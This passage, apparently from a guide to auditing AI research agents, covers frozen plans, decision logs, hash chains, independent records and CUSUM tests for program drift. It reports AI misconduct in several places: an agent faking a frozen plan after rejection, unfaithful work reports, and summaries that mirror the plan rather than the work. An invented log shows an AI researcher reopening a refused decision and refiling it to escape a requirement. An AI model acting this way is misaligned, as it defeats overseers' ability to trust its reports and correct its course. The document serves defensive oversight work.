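An auditor can recompute the plan's hash years later and compare it with the one deposited with an outside body. A match shows that the text is the same, and the outside body's record shows that the text existed by a certain date. A hash kept only on the team's own computer is much weaker evidence, because someone who edits the plan can replace the hash as well.

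The analysis plan in *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) was only weakly frozen. The study tested whether long, profession-specific instructions make an AI model better at scientific tasks. Its plan was a local file timestamped about 35 minutes before the first main run, and Kassis did not commit it to version control until the next morning. The evidence that the plan came first is therefore the file's timestamp and the study's own log. Anyone with access to a computer can change the timestamps of its files, and readers can't check the log against the underlying records because Kassis did not release them.

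There is no sign that Kassis backdated anything. The paper calls the file a prospective plan, not an external registration, and lists seven main deviations from it. The findings were also unfavorable to Kassis's own company, K-Dense, whose instructions lowered the solve rate on a set of bioinformatics problems by 10 percentage points. But readers have to rely on this indirect evidence, when depositing the plan outside the company would have taken a few minutes.

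Other AI studies fall in between. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run long experiments, the formal run would not start unless the hashes of 167 locked files matched. The lock covered the code, prompts and settings but not the preregistration documents, whose hashes the researchers recorded afterwards. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) has its plan, including one revision, in a public version history, so readers can check the order of events.

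An AI researcher may also try to fake a freeze. On AFS, an agent tried to freeze a manuscript whose reviewers had asked for revisions, and the software rejected the request. The agent then saved the file again with a label marking it as frozen, and recorded the rejection as its reason. Wang and colleagues have since blocked this workaround. The general remedy is to keep both the power to freeze and the deposited copy outside the AI researcher's permissions.

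Even a perfect freeze doesn't show what the planners had already seen. They could run an experiment in secret and then register the design that worked, or deposit ten different plans and later reveal the one that fits. The overseer can prevent multiple deposits by accepting only one plan per program. Secret experiments are harder to rule out, but a complete log of the AI researcher's computing before the freeze would help.

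### What designs for AI research enforce

The robot-navigation system gives each experiment a "card". Before training starts, the AI system writes down why it is running the experiment, what it expects and what result would prove it wrong. These entries can't be changed once the experiment runs. In one case a method improved the score by 2.6 points, but the threshold on its card was 3 points, so the system recorded the hypothesis as falsified. About three-quarters of the completed experiments ended with a falsified hypothesis, which is at least inconsistent with a system that rewrites its predictions to match its results.

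The effect of the cards is unknown because the researchers used them in both versions of the system they compared, one with and one without a component that supplied research direction. They conclude that structure alone is enough to prevent drift, but their evidence is a comparison with an earlier system that differed in several ways. Each card also covers only one experiment, like the mini-papers described earlier, so a research program could follow every card and still drift.

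AFS enforces its plans more strictly. An experiment can't start until a frozen preregistration exists, and the software compares the run's settings with the frozen ones item by item. Wang and colleagues moved these rules into software because models given only written instructions repeated the rules and then worked around them.

One of their examples shows how a frozen plan can change a conclusion. Working overnight without supervision, AFS estimated the temperature at which a simple model of a magnet loses its magnetism, a value that physicists know exactly. The plan predicted that a specified weighted fit to the data would agree with the exact value to within two standard errors. The first full draft reported success, but it used an unweighted fit, which was 1.17 standard errors from the exact value. The weighted fit was 2.8 standard errors away. Four rounds of AI review missed the switch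 before a person caught it, and the system then changed its verdict to "refuted". If the plan had specified only the two-standard-error threshold, either fit would have been allowed. Specifying the method made a difference only once somebody compared the draft with the plan.

Wang and colleagues say they have not evaluated AFS. They haven't compared it with other systems or switched off its checks one at a time, so we don't know how much its safeguards contribute.

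Vaccaro's template is a form for planning experiments on AI agents, and it enforces nothing by itself. It has fields for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding responses and the main statistical test. Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report every result. For studies that develop in stages, they can include if-then rules, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. This is probably the template's most useful feature for a research program, because researchers can respond to results without amending the plan.

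Researchers using the template also state how many prompts and models they tried before registering, and attest that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can still lie, although a written statement makes lying riskier. To show why such a form is needed, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number biases a model's estimates. Depending on the version, the bias was absent, reversed or stronger than in people. Vaccaro didn't test whether using the template reduces the problem.

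Measurements exist for two other designs, but they don't isolate the effect of freezing a plan. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that analyze brain scans. The system hashes and locks the plan before reading any outcome data, then applies five fixed checks to the result. If a claim fails, the agent may propose new analyses, but the software rejects any that change the question, the predicted direction, the datasets or the thresholds. The system wrongly accepted at most 3% of 150 deliberately flawed claims, compared with 23–38% for other methods. Those methods judged the same frozen claims, so the difference reflects the checks rather than the freeze.

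Thomas and colleagues tested a protocol in which researchers register the whole experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the experiment to that model. The test used two questions where the true effect was zero, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. Setups that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for one question and 72.7% for the other. In a preregistered follow-up, six of seven misleading setups failed on the new model. The benefit comes from fresh test material as well as from the commitment, and it applies to single findings, not the direction of a research program. But an overseer could use the same idea by reserving some tests for models or data that don't exist when the plan is frozen.

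### When the plan itself is at fault

Vague wording is the most common weakness in ordinary science too. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* lists insufficient detail first among its reasons for rejecting plans before review, and notes that authors often neglect the rules for excluding data. An AI's fluent writing may hide the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AI-generated hypotheses that sound scientific but don't imply any experiment that could test them.

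One useful defense is for the overseer to ask someone outside the project, before the plan is frozen, to design the worst program that would still comply with every clause. Suppose the compute clause above had required an average of 55% since the start of the program, instead of 55% in each month. A hostile reader would notice that after a year at 60%, the program could give question A no compute for a month and still average 55.4%. Another AI model can do some of this reading cheaply, but a model from the same developer may share the AI researcher's blind spots, so a person should at least read the aim and the conditions for change.

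A more serious problem arises if the AI researcher helped to write the plan, because the plan may already reflect the AI's preferences. A program that follows such a plan perfectly will show no drift. The farming-cooperative experiment, in which analysts mostly chose the option their agent favored, suggests that an overseer might adopt an AI's preferences at this stage without noticing.

The robot-navigation study shows how naturally this can happen. Its direction-setting component, kkanbu, answers questions on behalf of a human researcher, using a profile of 54 statements about what makes research worthwhile. The researcher stated 12 of them directly. The other 42 came from interviews that an AI model conducted, and the researcher then approved them. The paper presents this as a strength because the interviews produced views that the researcher had not put into words before. An auditor has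 reason to be cautious, however, because approving statements one by one is per-change review applied to the aim.

The profile also seems to have affected what the system studied. It lists four ways to improve performance, one of which is adapting a robot's behavior after training. Five experiments in the version with kkanbu tried this, and none of the 34 in the other version did. A different person ran each version, so the profile may not fully explain the difference.

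People can write the aim, the reason and the ranking of questions before asking the AI researcher for suggestions. The AI can then criticize the draft, and the overseer can keep both versions so that an auditor sees what changed after its comments. AFS has a partial safeguard of this kind. When a model summarizes the user's research goals, the software checks that the passages the model cites appeared in the user's messages. This prevents invented goals, but a model could still quote selectively, and the user may have picked up a goal from an AI in an earlier conversation.

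Some projects deliberately give up this protection. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the AI agent chooses its own topic and commits its plans and the record of that choice before the experiments that use them. An auditor can use these records to check whether the agent followed its plan, but not whether anyone else would have wanted that plan.

People can write a plan without any AI influence and still get it wrong. The AFS magnet study took almost nine hours of computing, although its plan predicted two. A bad estimate like this is easy to spot, but a flawed measure of success could mislead a program for years while every audit found perfect compliance. Vaccaro concedes that strict adherence can force researchers to report analyses they later recognize as poor. This is why plans allow amendments, which the overseer can judge against the stated reason for the aim.

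An overseer can also reduce the risk by running a short exploratory phase with a small budget before freezing the plan. Its results might show that a measure doesn't work or that a question is ill-posed while the plan is still easy to change. If an AI researcher runs this phase, it also decides which early results the overseer sees, so the overseer should write down the aim before the phase begins.

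## Recording decisions and reversals

An auditor can tell that a program has changed by comparing it with its baseline plan, but needs the decision log to find out how it changed. The log has to be detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to understand the decisions.

### What an entry needs

| Field | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Date | Whether the decision came before or after the results it affects |
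| Decision | What the program will do from now on |
| Alternatives rejected | What else the program could have done |
| Proposer | Whether most changes come from the AI researcher |
| Evidence available then | Whether the decision was reasonable without hindsight |
| Approver | Who accepted the change and can explain why |
| Plan clause affected | Which of the plan's rules for changes applied |
| Expected effect on direction | Whether many small effects point the same way |
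| Earlier decision reversed | Whether the overseer had already settled the question |

*Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), a proposal for recording how AI systems run scientific instruments, has a similar list: the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the action chosen, any human override and the outcome. It has no field for a plan clause or an earlier decision, probably because it describes single experiments, but an audit of a whole program needs both.

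A log of everything would be unreadable. *Beyond FAIR Data* points out that a fixed script can take thousands of measurements without anyone making a new decision, while one decision can redirect a project. A workable rule is to write an entry whenever a choice affects a clause of the plan or reopens an earlier entry, and to rely on the code history for the rest.

### Why reversals need their own type of entry

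A reversal is a decision that undoes or overrides an earlier recorded decision. If the log lists it as an ordinary decision, a reader may see a sensible switch to a measure that needs fewer resources and never learn that the overseer had refused the same switch twice. A reversal entry should therefore link to the original decision and list the new evidence since then.

It should also count how often anyone has reopened the question, including failed attempts. A refused request changes nothing in the program, so it leaves no trace unless somebody logs it. This count is k in the earlier relitigation formula, (1 − p)^k, and an auditor who sees only the successful attempt will think k was 1.

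The following log comes from the imaginary program on tests for deception. The program's plan judges its measure of success against experts' reading of 200 random transcripts per study. The log omits most of the rejected alternatives to keep the table short.

| Entry | Proposal | Evidence then | Outcome | Clause | Expected effect | Reopens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (March 3) | Overseer: keep the experts, reject an AI grader | Grader agreed with experts on 91 of 100 transcripts | Approved, reviewer 1 | Measure of success | None | None |
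| 19 (March 24) | AI researcher: switch to the AI grader | The same 91 of 100 | Refused, reviewer 1 | Measure of success | Faster studies | Entry 12, first time |
| 27 (April 14) | AI researcher: switch to the AI grader | The same 91 of 100 | Refused, reviewer 2 | Measure of success | Faster studies | Entry 12, second time |
| 31 (April 21) | AI researcher: experts read 50 transcripts, not 200 | Two studies are waiting for the experts | Approved, reviewer 2 | Methods | None | None |
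| 38 (May 12) | AI researcher: switch to the AI grader | The same 91 of 100, and results from 50 transcripts are noisy | Approved, reviewer 3 | Methods | None | Entry 12, third time (reversed) |

Each entry looks reasonable by itself, but together they show that the decision to keep the experts was reversed even though nobody had learned anything new about the grader. The only new argument in May was that 50 transcripts give noisy results. This is true, since cutting a sample to a quarter of its size doubles the standard error, but the sample was small because the AI researcher had asked for the cut three weeks earlier. The reviewer who gave the approval had also not handled the question before.

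Another problem is that, in the clause column, the AI researcher filed its first two requests under the measure of success but the last one under methods. When the measure of success changes, the plan requires the next three studies to report both the old and the new measure, so the experts would have had to keep reading. The plan doesn't require this when a method changes.

These entries don't establish a motive, because an AI researcher that honestly believed in the grader could leave the same log, and it might be right about the grader. But the overseer now has a good reason to reconsider the question using all five entries together. In a longer log, an auditor could also test whether reversals tend to favor one direction.

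Reversal entries don't catch every change of aim. In one of the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent failed to build a detector, argued that no such detector could exist, and wrote a paper about that instead. It never formally abandoned its first goal, so there was no earlier decision for it to reverse. The experiment required a paper, which may have encouraged the change. Neither agent in the study dropped its approach and started again, although AI reviewers consistently gave the work negative verdicts. A log needs a separate entry type for a change of aim, whether or not the change reverses an earlier decision.

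### Two research logs from 2026

Lencevicius (2026) published an unusually thorough log in *When the Harness Decides Success*. A harness is the software that runs an AI agent and controls, among other things, how much of its earlier work the model sees. Lencevicius wanted to know why one harness scored far higher than another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. He froze the plan on October 1, 2026, before the first paid run, and made eight amendments, R1 to R8, by October 18. A table links every change to a dated amendment or an entry in the decisions log, and describes how the change affected the paper. It includes small mistakes, such as a run he left off a list.

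Several changes came after Lencevicius knew some of the results. R6, on October 9, cut the study to save money, leaving one counted run for each combination of game and harness configuration instead of the planned two. R7, a day later, raised the limit on the length of the summaries that replace an agent's older turns, because three runs had ended when their summaries came back empty. It also replaced one of these runs, although he had already seen how far the original got.

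The original run scored 71.43 and the replacement scored 18.06. With the replacement, one component of the better harness (sending the model its own earlier reasoning) accounts for 57% of the gap between the harnesses, which satisfies a registered prediction of at least half. With the original run, it accounts for only 35%, and neither of the study's two competing predictions holds.

R7 had a sound technical reason, and the benchmark's own software later dropped the same limit because of the same failure. The amendment was so consequential because R6 had removed each combination's second run. With two runs, a single replacement would have mattered less. A reader has to combine the two entries to see this, and can do so only because Lencevicius recorded both and also reported the result under the old rules. He made every recorded decision himself, so the log lacks a separate approver.

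*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* logged every message sent to its research agents. Over five runs, the agents received 12 messages to resume after usage limits, 2 to resume after other stops, and 5 that passed on reviews. None contained research advice. The plan called for five new runs and excluded an earlier pilot. After three of the new runs had finished and their results were known, the researcher amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run and cancelled the fifth new run. The stated reason was that the pilot had used identical instructions, models and settings. The paper still reports the change as a deviation because it added a run whose result was already known and ended the series early.

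The message log shows no human influence on what the agents studied, but it begins after the researcher had revised the instructions over 13 development runs. In one revision, he stopped restricting the agents to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidate questions were about societal problems. The paper documents these revisions separately. An overseer's log should start while people are still drafting the plan, because they may make the most influential decisions then.

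The records also helped a reviewer catch a mistake in the final run. Before seeing the results, the research agent had written a rule for qualifying its main claim. Planned control tests with scrambled data then produced effects as large as those from the real data, but the agent's draft did not apply the rule. A second AI model re-ran the study from its records and noticed the omission, and the agent changed its conclusion to say that the effect had not been established.

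### Finding the decisions in a long record

Someone reviewing an agent's week of autonomous research needs to know which key decisions it made, which paths it abandoned and which it never explored. Even a complete record may not make these easy to find. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use AI agents, and all of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

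Suh and colleagues then built a tool that displays an agent's run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the paths the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with the tool and another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. Their median rating of how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with the tool and 3.8 without it.

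The ordinary transcript contained the same abandoned paths, but participants often failed to find them. An average run of about 84 minutes left 22 options for later and ruled out 6. However, these results are participants' own ratings, and Suh and colleagues don't report whether people who felt they understood the decisions had understood them correctly.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a way to measure how easily people can check AI research. Their Auditable Autonomous Research standard requires that an independent reviewer can verify a claim with far less effort than the agent spent producing it. The reviewer may use only the agent's output, the cited sources and a structured map of how the sources led to the claims. The standard has four measures:

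- Provenance coverage is the number of claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by the number of claims.
- Provenance soundness is the number of citations whose source really supports the claim, divided by the number of citations.
- Contradiction transparency is the number of conflicts between sources that the agent reports, divided by the number that exist.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

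In their worked example, a report makes three claims, and a reader can trace only one to its sources, so coverage is 0.33. One citation in four supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The report mentions neither of two conflicts in the evidence, so transparency is 0.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary timestamped logs are not enough, because they record what an agent did but not why. Their main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system that tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation, yet its paper presented this as a gain in efficiency. The logs showed which code had run, but independent evaluators spent hours working out how the system had reached its conclusion.

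Rasheed and colleagues have proposed the standard but have not tested it on working agents. Contradiction transparency may be hard to calculate because someone has to find all the conflicts first. The bigger limitation for a trajectory audit is that the four measures apply to claims, so a program could score perfectly on all of them while answering the wrong question.

Two of the measures adapt well to a decision log, though. Coverage could be the share of deviations from the baseline plan that have a log entry, and soundness could be the share of entries whose cited evidence supports the decision. An overseer could track both across audits.

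### What a hash chain proves

Append-only storage lets people add entries but not change or delete them. If an entry contains a mistake, it stays in the log and a later entry corrects it. A hash chain lets an auditor detect violations of this rule. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a typical version, in which software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the hash of the entry before:

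h(i) = H(h(i − 1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone changes "refused" to "approved" in entry 19 of the sample log, the hash of entry 19 no longer matches, and neither does any later hash, because each hash depends on the one before it.

As with the frozen plan, an outside party needs to hold a copy of the latest hash, because someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 19 onward. With daily deposits of the hash, that person could secretly rewrite at most one day's entries.

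The computing resources needed to keep a decision log are not a serious obstacle. *Right to History* (2026) describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs that now covers billions of the certificates that identify websites. It also cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

A hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making a harness falsify its own record while an agent was working. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

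It also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a better algorithm can't fix this. An AI researcher might have made only the decisions in its log, or it might have made one more and not recorded it. The log, the hashes and the deposited copies would be identical in both cases, so any method that examines only these must give the same result in both, and can't certify that the log is complete.

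Zhao also shows that disproving a claim is easier than confirming it. An auditor can refute "a person approved every change of method" by finding one change that is missing from a complete record of approvals. Confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have captured every change.

### When the AI researcher writes the log

The agent under review often writes its own log. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, the researchers instructed their agent to document its completed work, its decisions and reasons, and every file it changed. This is a convenient way to get a detailed log, but an audit that relies on it alone uses the agent's own account to judge whether the agent has drifted.

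Evidence from programming suggests that agents' accounts of their work contain many errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against records of what the agents had done and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or failed to support. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, 69% overstated success. In a typical case, an agent announced that it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and saw the same error again.

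*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions with coding agents and found that the agents' summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries should leave things out, and the rate may differ for decision logs, which are not accounts of finished programming tasks. A more directly relevant finding is that as the work departed further from the agent's stated plan, the summary increasingly resembled the plan instead of the work. If decision logs follow the same pattern, they will be least reliable when a program has drifted most.

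Careful reading doesn't solve this. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 agent records and mixed in the unaltered originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Dai and colleagues had chosen alterations that were hard to spot even with both versions side by side, so cruder falsifications are presumably easier to catch.

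The AI researcher's entries are still worth keeping. They may contain the only statement of its reasons, and they commit it to an account that an auditor can compare with other evidence. The overseer needs some of that evidence to come from a source other than the AI researcher.

### Entries and records from someone else

The simplest improvement is for approvers to write their own entries. Zhao illustrates why with an invented case in which an agent emails a document outside a firm. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one, so the confirmation shows only that the agent's software logged a click.

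The approver could sign in to a system that the AI researcher can't write to and approve the exact text of a proposal along with its hash, so that the AI researcher can't reword the proposal afterwards. Zhao considers it acceptable to approve related changes in batches, and warns that approving every action separately may lead people to trust the automated system too readily.

An approver's entry proves that a person agreed to a particular text, but not that the text was accurate or that the reasons were the approver's own. In the farming-cooperative experiment, most analysts explained their choices with the agent's arguments. It may help if approvers write down how they expect a change to affect the program before they read the AI researcher's estimate.

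A second safeguard is to compare the log with records that the AI researcher doesn't write, such as the code history and the computing cluster's list of runs. The comparison has to cover both runs with no matching entry, which suggest an unrecorded decision, and entries for experiments with no matching run, which suggest work that never happened. The code history counts as independent only if the AI researcher can't rewrite it.

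This kind of comparison works well for agents' action records. Dai and colleagues kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also found a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. In 19 of 28 runs, it had left some of the model's attempted actions out of its record because it rejected replies in the wrong format and didn't save them.

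Research logs also contain innocent mistakes. In three of the five runs reported in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the research agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. The paper takes all its times from records kept by a separate management agent.

People comparing runs with the log can check only a sample. Suppose 3% of an AI researcher's runs have no log entry. An auditor who checks 100 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.97^100). If only one run in a thousand is missing from the log, the chance is under 10%. Spot checks therefore usually reveal frequent omissions but are likely to miss an isolated one, which could be the run that redirected the program. Software can match every run to an entry, leaving people free to judge whether a sample of the entries describes the runs accurately.

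Even complete computing records leave a gap when an AI researcher quietly stops working on a question, because stopping produces no run for an auditor to match. To find these cases, the auditor has to search the baseline plan for questions with neither recent runs nor a log entry explaining why the work stopped.

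## Measuring how far the program has moved

With a frozen baseline plan and a decision log, an auditor can measure how far a program has moved. People have to compare the parts of the plan written in words, such as the aim and the questions, but statistical tests help with numerical parts, such as the compute shares. The overseer needs to know what changed before judging whether the change was a good idea.

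### Matching each part of the plan with its counterpart

The auditor lists every element of the baseline plan, then looks for each one's counterpart in the current program. Starting from the plan also turns up questions that researchers have silently abandoned.

AI auditors seem especially likely to miss omissions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI models that grade clinical notes written by other AI systems. Across eight designs, these judges detected added or altered content well, but did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with one fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness did not fix this. Detection partly recovered when the judges checked each fact in the transcript against the note, so an AI auditor should probably work through a plan one element at a time too.

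Medical researchers have a standard way to classify differences between a trial's planned and published outcomes. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 studies that compared the main outcomes in trial registries with those in the published articles. They sorted discrepancies into five types: a planned outcome disappeared, a new one appeared, a main outcome became secondary, a secondary outcome became a main one, or the time of measurement changed.

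A research program needs slightly broader categories, because its questions can grow or shrink as well as disappear. The table applies six of them (kept, narrowed, widened, replaced, dropped and added) to the imaginary program on tests for deception. A full audit should also include the ranking of the questions as an element, since otherwise it would count a demoted question as kept.

| Element | Baseline plan | Now | Class | Weight | Change |
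|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Do the laboratory's deception tests work on models that recognize a test? | The same | Kept | 5 | 0 |
| Question A | Does detection get worse in three named models? | Studied in one of the three | Narrowed | 4 | 0.5 |
| Question B | Which cues give a test away? | Also how to disguise the cues | Widened | 2 | 0.5 |
| Measure of success | Judged against experts' reading | Judged against an AI grader | Replaced | 4 | 1 |
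| Stopping rule for B | End after three weak studies in a row | B continued after the third | Dropped | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt leaderboard | None | Updated weekly | Added | 2 | 1 |

The weights reflect importance, and the last column records how much of each element changed. An auditor can combine them into one score:

score = Σ(weight × change) ÷ Σ(weight)

Here the score is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. The overseer should set the weights when freezing the plan, because anyone who sets them later can choose weights that make the changes look small. An added element has no weight in the plan, so this example gives the leaderboard the same weight as question B, the part of the plan closest to it.

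The score is useful for comparing successive audits, but on its own it can understate a major change. If the program had replaced its aim and kept everything else, the score would be only 5 ÷ 16, or 0.31. A change of aim should therefore be reported directly to the overseer, whatever the score.

Software can do part of this work. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares a study's registered plan with the resulting paper. The user chooses which features to compare. For each one, the software retrieves the most relevant passages from both documents, and a language model returns a verdict of "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence", with quotations that the user can check. By default, the model judges each feature separately, because reporting a mismatch in the hypotheses, for example, may make it more likely to report one in the analyses.

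In their invented example of a diabetes trial, the plan excludes patients whose kidney function is below 30 units, but the paper excludes those below 45. A reader could easily miss this difference. The tool also fails to find a planned secondary outcome in the paper, and reports insufficient evidence because the result might be in a supplement. An auditor of a research program should keep looking after a verdict like that, because the tool would also give it if the researchers had abandoned the question.

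Cummins and colleagues have not yet formally measured the tool's accuracy, although their impression from testing is favorable. They point out that researchers disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the team plans to test whether the tool agrees with people at least as well as people agree with one another.

People can agree closely when the plan is clear. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals, three reviewers reached a kappa of 0.872, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the study had first excluded 27 of 312 registered trials because their main outcomes were too imprecise. Vague entries can be much more common. In *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, only 44% of 162 registered outcomes specified both the method and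 the time of measurement. The auditor of a research program can't exclude vague elements, because drift is easiest to hide in them.

### Coding which way each change points

The auditor also needs to record the direction of each change. Clinical researchers do this with written rules. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts a discrepancy as favoring significant results if a planned main outcome lost that status and was not significant, or if a new or promoted main outcome was significant. But Jones and colleagues report that in as many as half of the trials, researchers could not tell whether the change had favored a significant result, so coders need the option of answering "can't tell".

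In a research program, direction could mean closeness to what the AI researcher has argued for. The coding might go as follows:

1. Someone who won't do any coding lists positions from the decision log, such as "use the AI grader" or "spend more on question B". The list mixes the AI researcher's positions with other people's and leaves out all names.
2. Two or more coders see the old and new versions of each changed element, in random order. They decide separately which version is closer to each position.
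3. The auditor measures how well the coders agree, and only then matches their answers with the proposers in the log.

The coders should see a neutral description of each version, because the style of the original proposal might show that an AI wrote it, which could influence their coding. In a study of mammogram readings cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

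If AI models do the coding, the auditor should commit to their instructions beforehand. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only an AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Someone who tried several versions of the instructions could get very different drift scores and pick the one they wanted.

### Distance from the baseline

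In the compute example, the program's main question, question A, lost exactly 2 points of its 60% share at every change. Real changes would vary, so suppose instead that the loss at each change is random, with a mean of μ points and a standard deviation, σ, of 3 points. The mean μ is 2 in a drifting program and 0 in a program without drift, where the compute that some changes take from question A is, on average, given back by others.

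The simplest test measures the distance between the current share and the original 60%, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds 10 percentage points. In the drifting program, the average distance reaches 12 points at the sixth change. The alarm is quick, and the overseer can understand it without statistics.

But random changes also add up. After n undirected changes, the distance has a standard deviation of 3√n, which is 13.4 points after twenty changes. By then, the program has about a 46% chance of being more than 10 points from its baseline, and roughly a 75% chance of having crossed that limit at least once.

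Not all of these are false alarms. Even if question A's share moved from 60% to 45% by chance, the program has departed from its plan, and the overseer should know. But the distance alone doesn't show that something pushed the program in that direction.

### Adding up small pushes

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which detects sustained shifts and was designed for factory inspection. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a plain running total of the deviations wanders ever further from zero even when nothing is wrong. Page's method therefore subtracts a small allowance, k, from every observation, which pulls the total down unless there is a real shift. It also resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

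In the compute example, x_t is the number of points that change t takes from question A. The plain running total of these changes is the distance from the baseline, and CUSUM modifies it:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The auditor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a level h. Bourazas recommends setting k to half the shift that the test should detect, so k is 1 point for a drift of 2 points per change. The table shows seven changes from an invented program, with h set at 8.

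| Change | Points taken from A | A's share | Distance | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 56% | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 59% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 54% | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 53% | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 45% | 15 | 9 (alarm) |

CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the push began. The usual estimate is the observation just after the total was last at zero. Here that is change 3, so the auditor would start reading the log at that entry.

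The choice of h balances slow detection against false alarms. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of observations before an alarm:

average number ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

In this example Δ is (μ − k) ÷ σ, and b is h ÷ σ + 1.166. With k = 1 and h = 8, b is about 3.83. Without drift, Δ is −1/3 and the formula gives one false alarm per 42 changes. With a drift of 2 points per change, Δ is +1/3 and the alarm comes after about 7 changes. The next table adds a stricter setting and a slower drift.

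| Alarm level h | Changes until an alarm, no drift | Drift of 0.5 points | Drift of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42 | 24 | 7 |
| 15 | 252 | 86 | 14 |

One false alarm per 42 changes is probably acceptable if an alarm only means that someone spends an afternoon reviewing the log, but the higher level looks better if an alarm halts the program.

CUSUM has good theoretical support. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that among methods with the same false alarm rate, none has the shortest delay for every possible starting point of a change. Lorden therefore proposed judging methods by their worst-case delay. According to Bourazas, George Moustakides later proved that when a shift is the size CUSUM is tuned to, CUSUM detects it faster on average than any other chart with the same false alarm rate.

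Per-change review judges each observation on its own, which makes it much slower than CUSUM at detecting small shifts. A table from JMP, a statistical software maker, compares CUSUM with a standard chart that also judges observations individually. To detect a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, close to the 2-point drift in the compute example, CUSUM needs 17 observations on average and the standard chart needs 82. The standard chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so per-change review is still better for catching a sudden large change.

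CUSUM works poorly when drift is slower than k, because the total still falls on average and an alarm depends on a run of chance increases. According to *Many Steps into One* (2026), some analyses of badly tuned CUSUMs assume that the total rises after the change. With h at 15, a drift of half a point per change would trigger an alarm after 86 changes on average, and question A would have lost about 43 points by then. The average distance would pass the 10-point limit after 21 changes. An AI researcher that knew k could keep its drift below it, so the auditor should keep the distance test too.

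The formula also assumes that changes are independent, but in research they often come in clusters because one approved change makes others necessary. In Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm per 200 observations gives one per 38 when neighboring observations have a correlation of 0.5. Counting a group of linked changes as a single change would reduce the problem.

### Counting which way reversals go

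The reversal entries in the decision log provide a third test. Suppose the log contains 16 reversals, and 13 of them moved the program toward a position that the AI researcher had argued for earlier. If either direction were equally likely, the probability of 13 or more would be

(560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 2^16 ≈ 0.011

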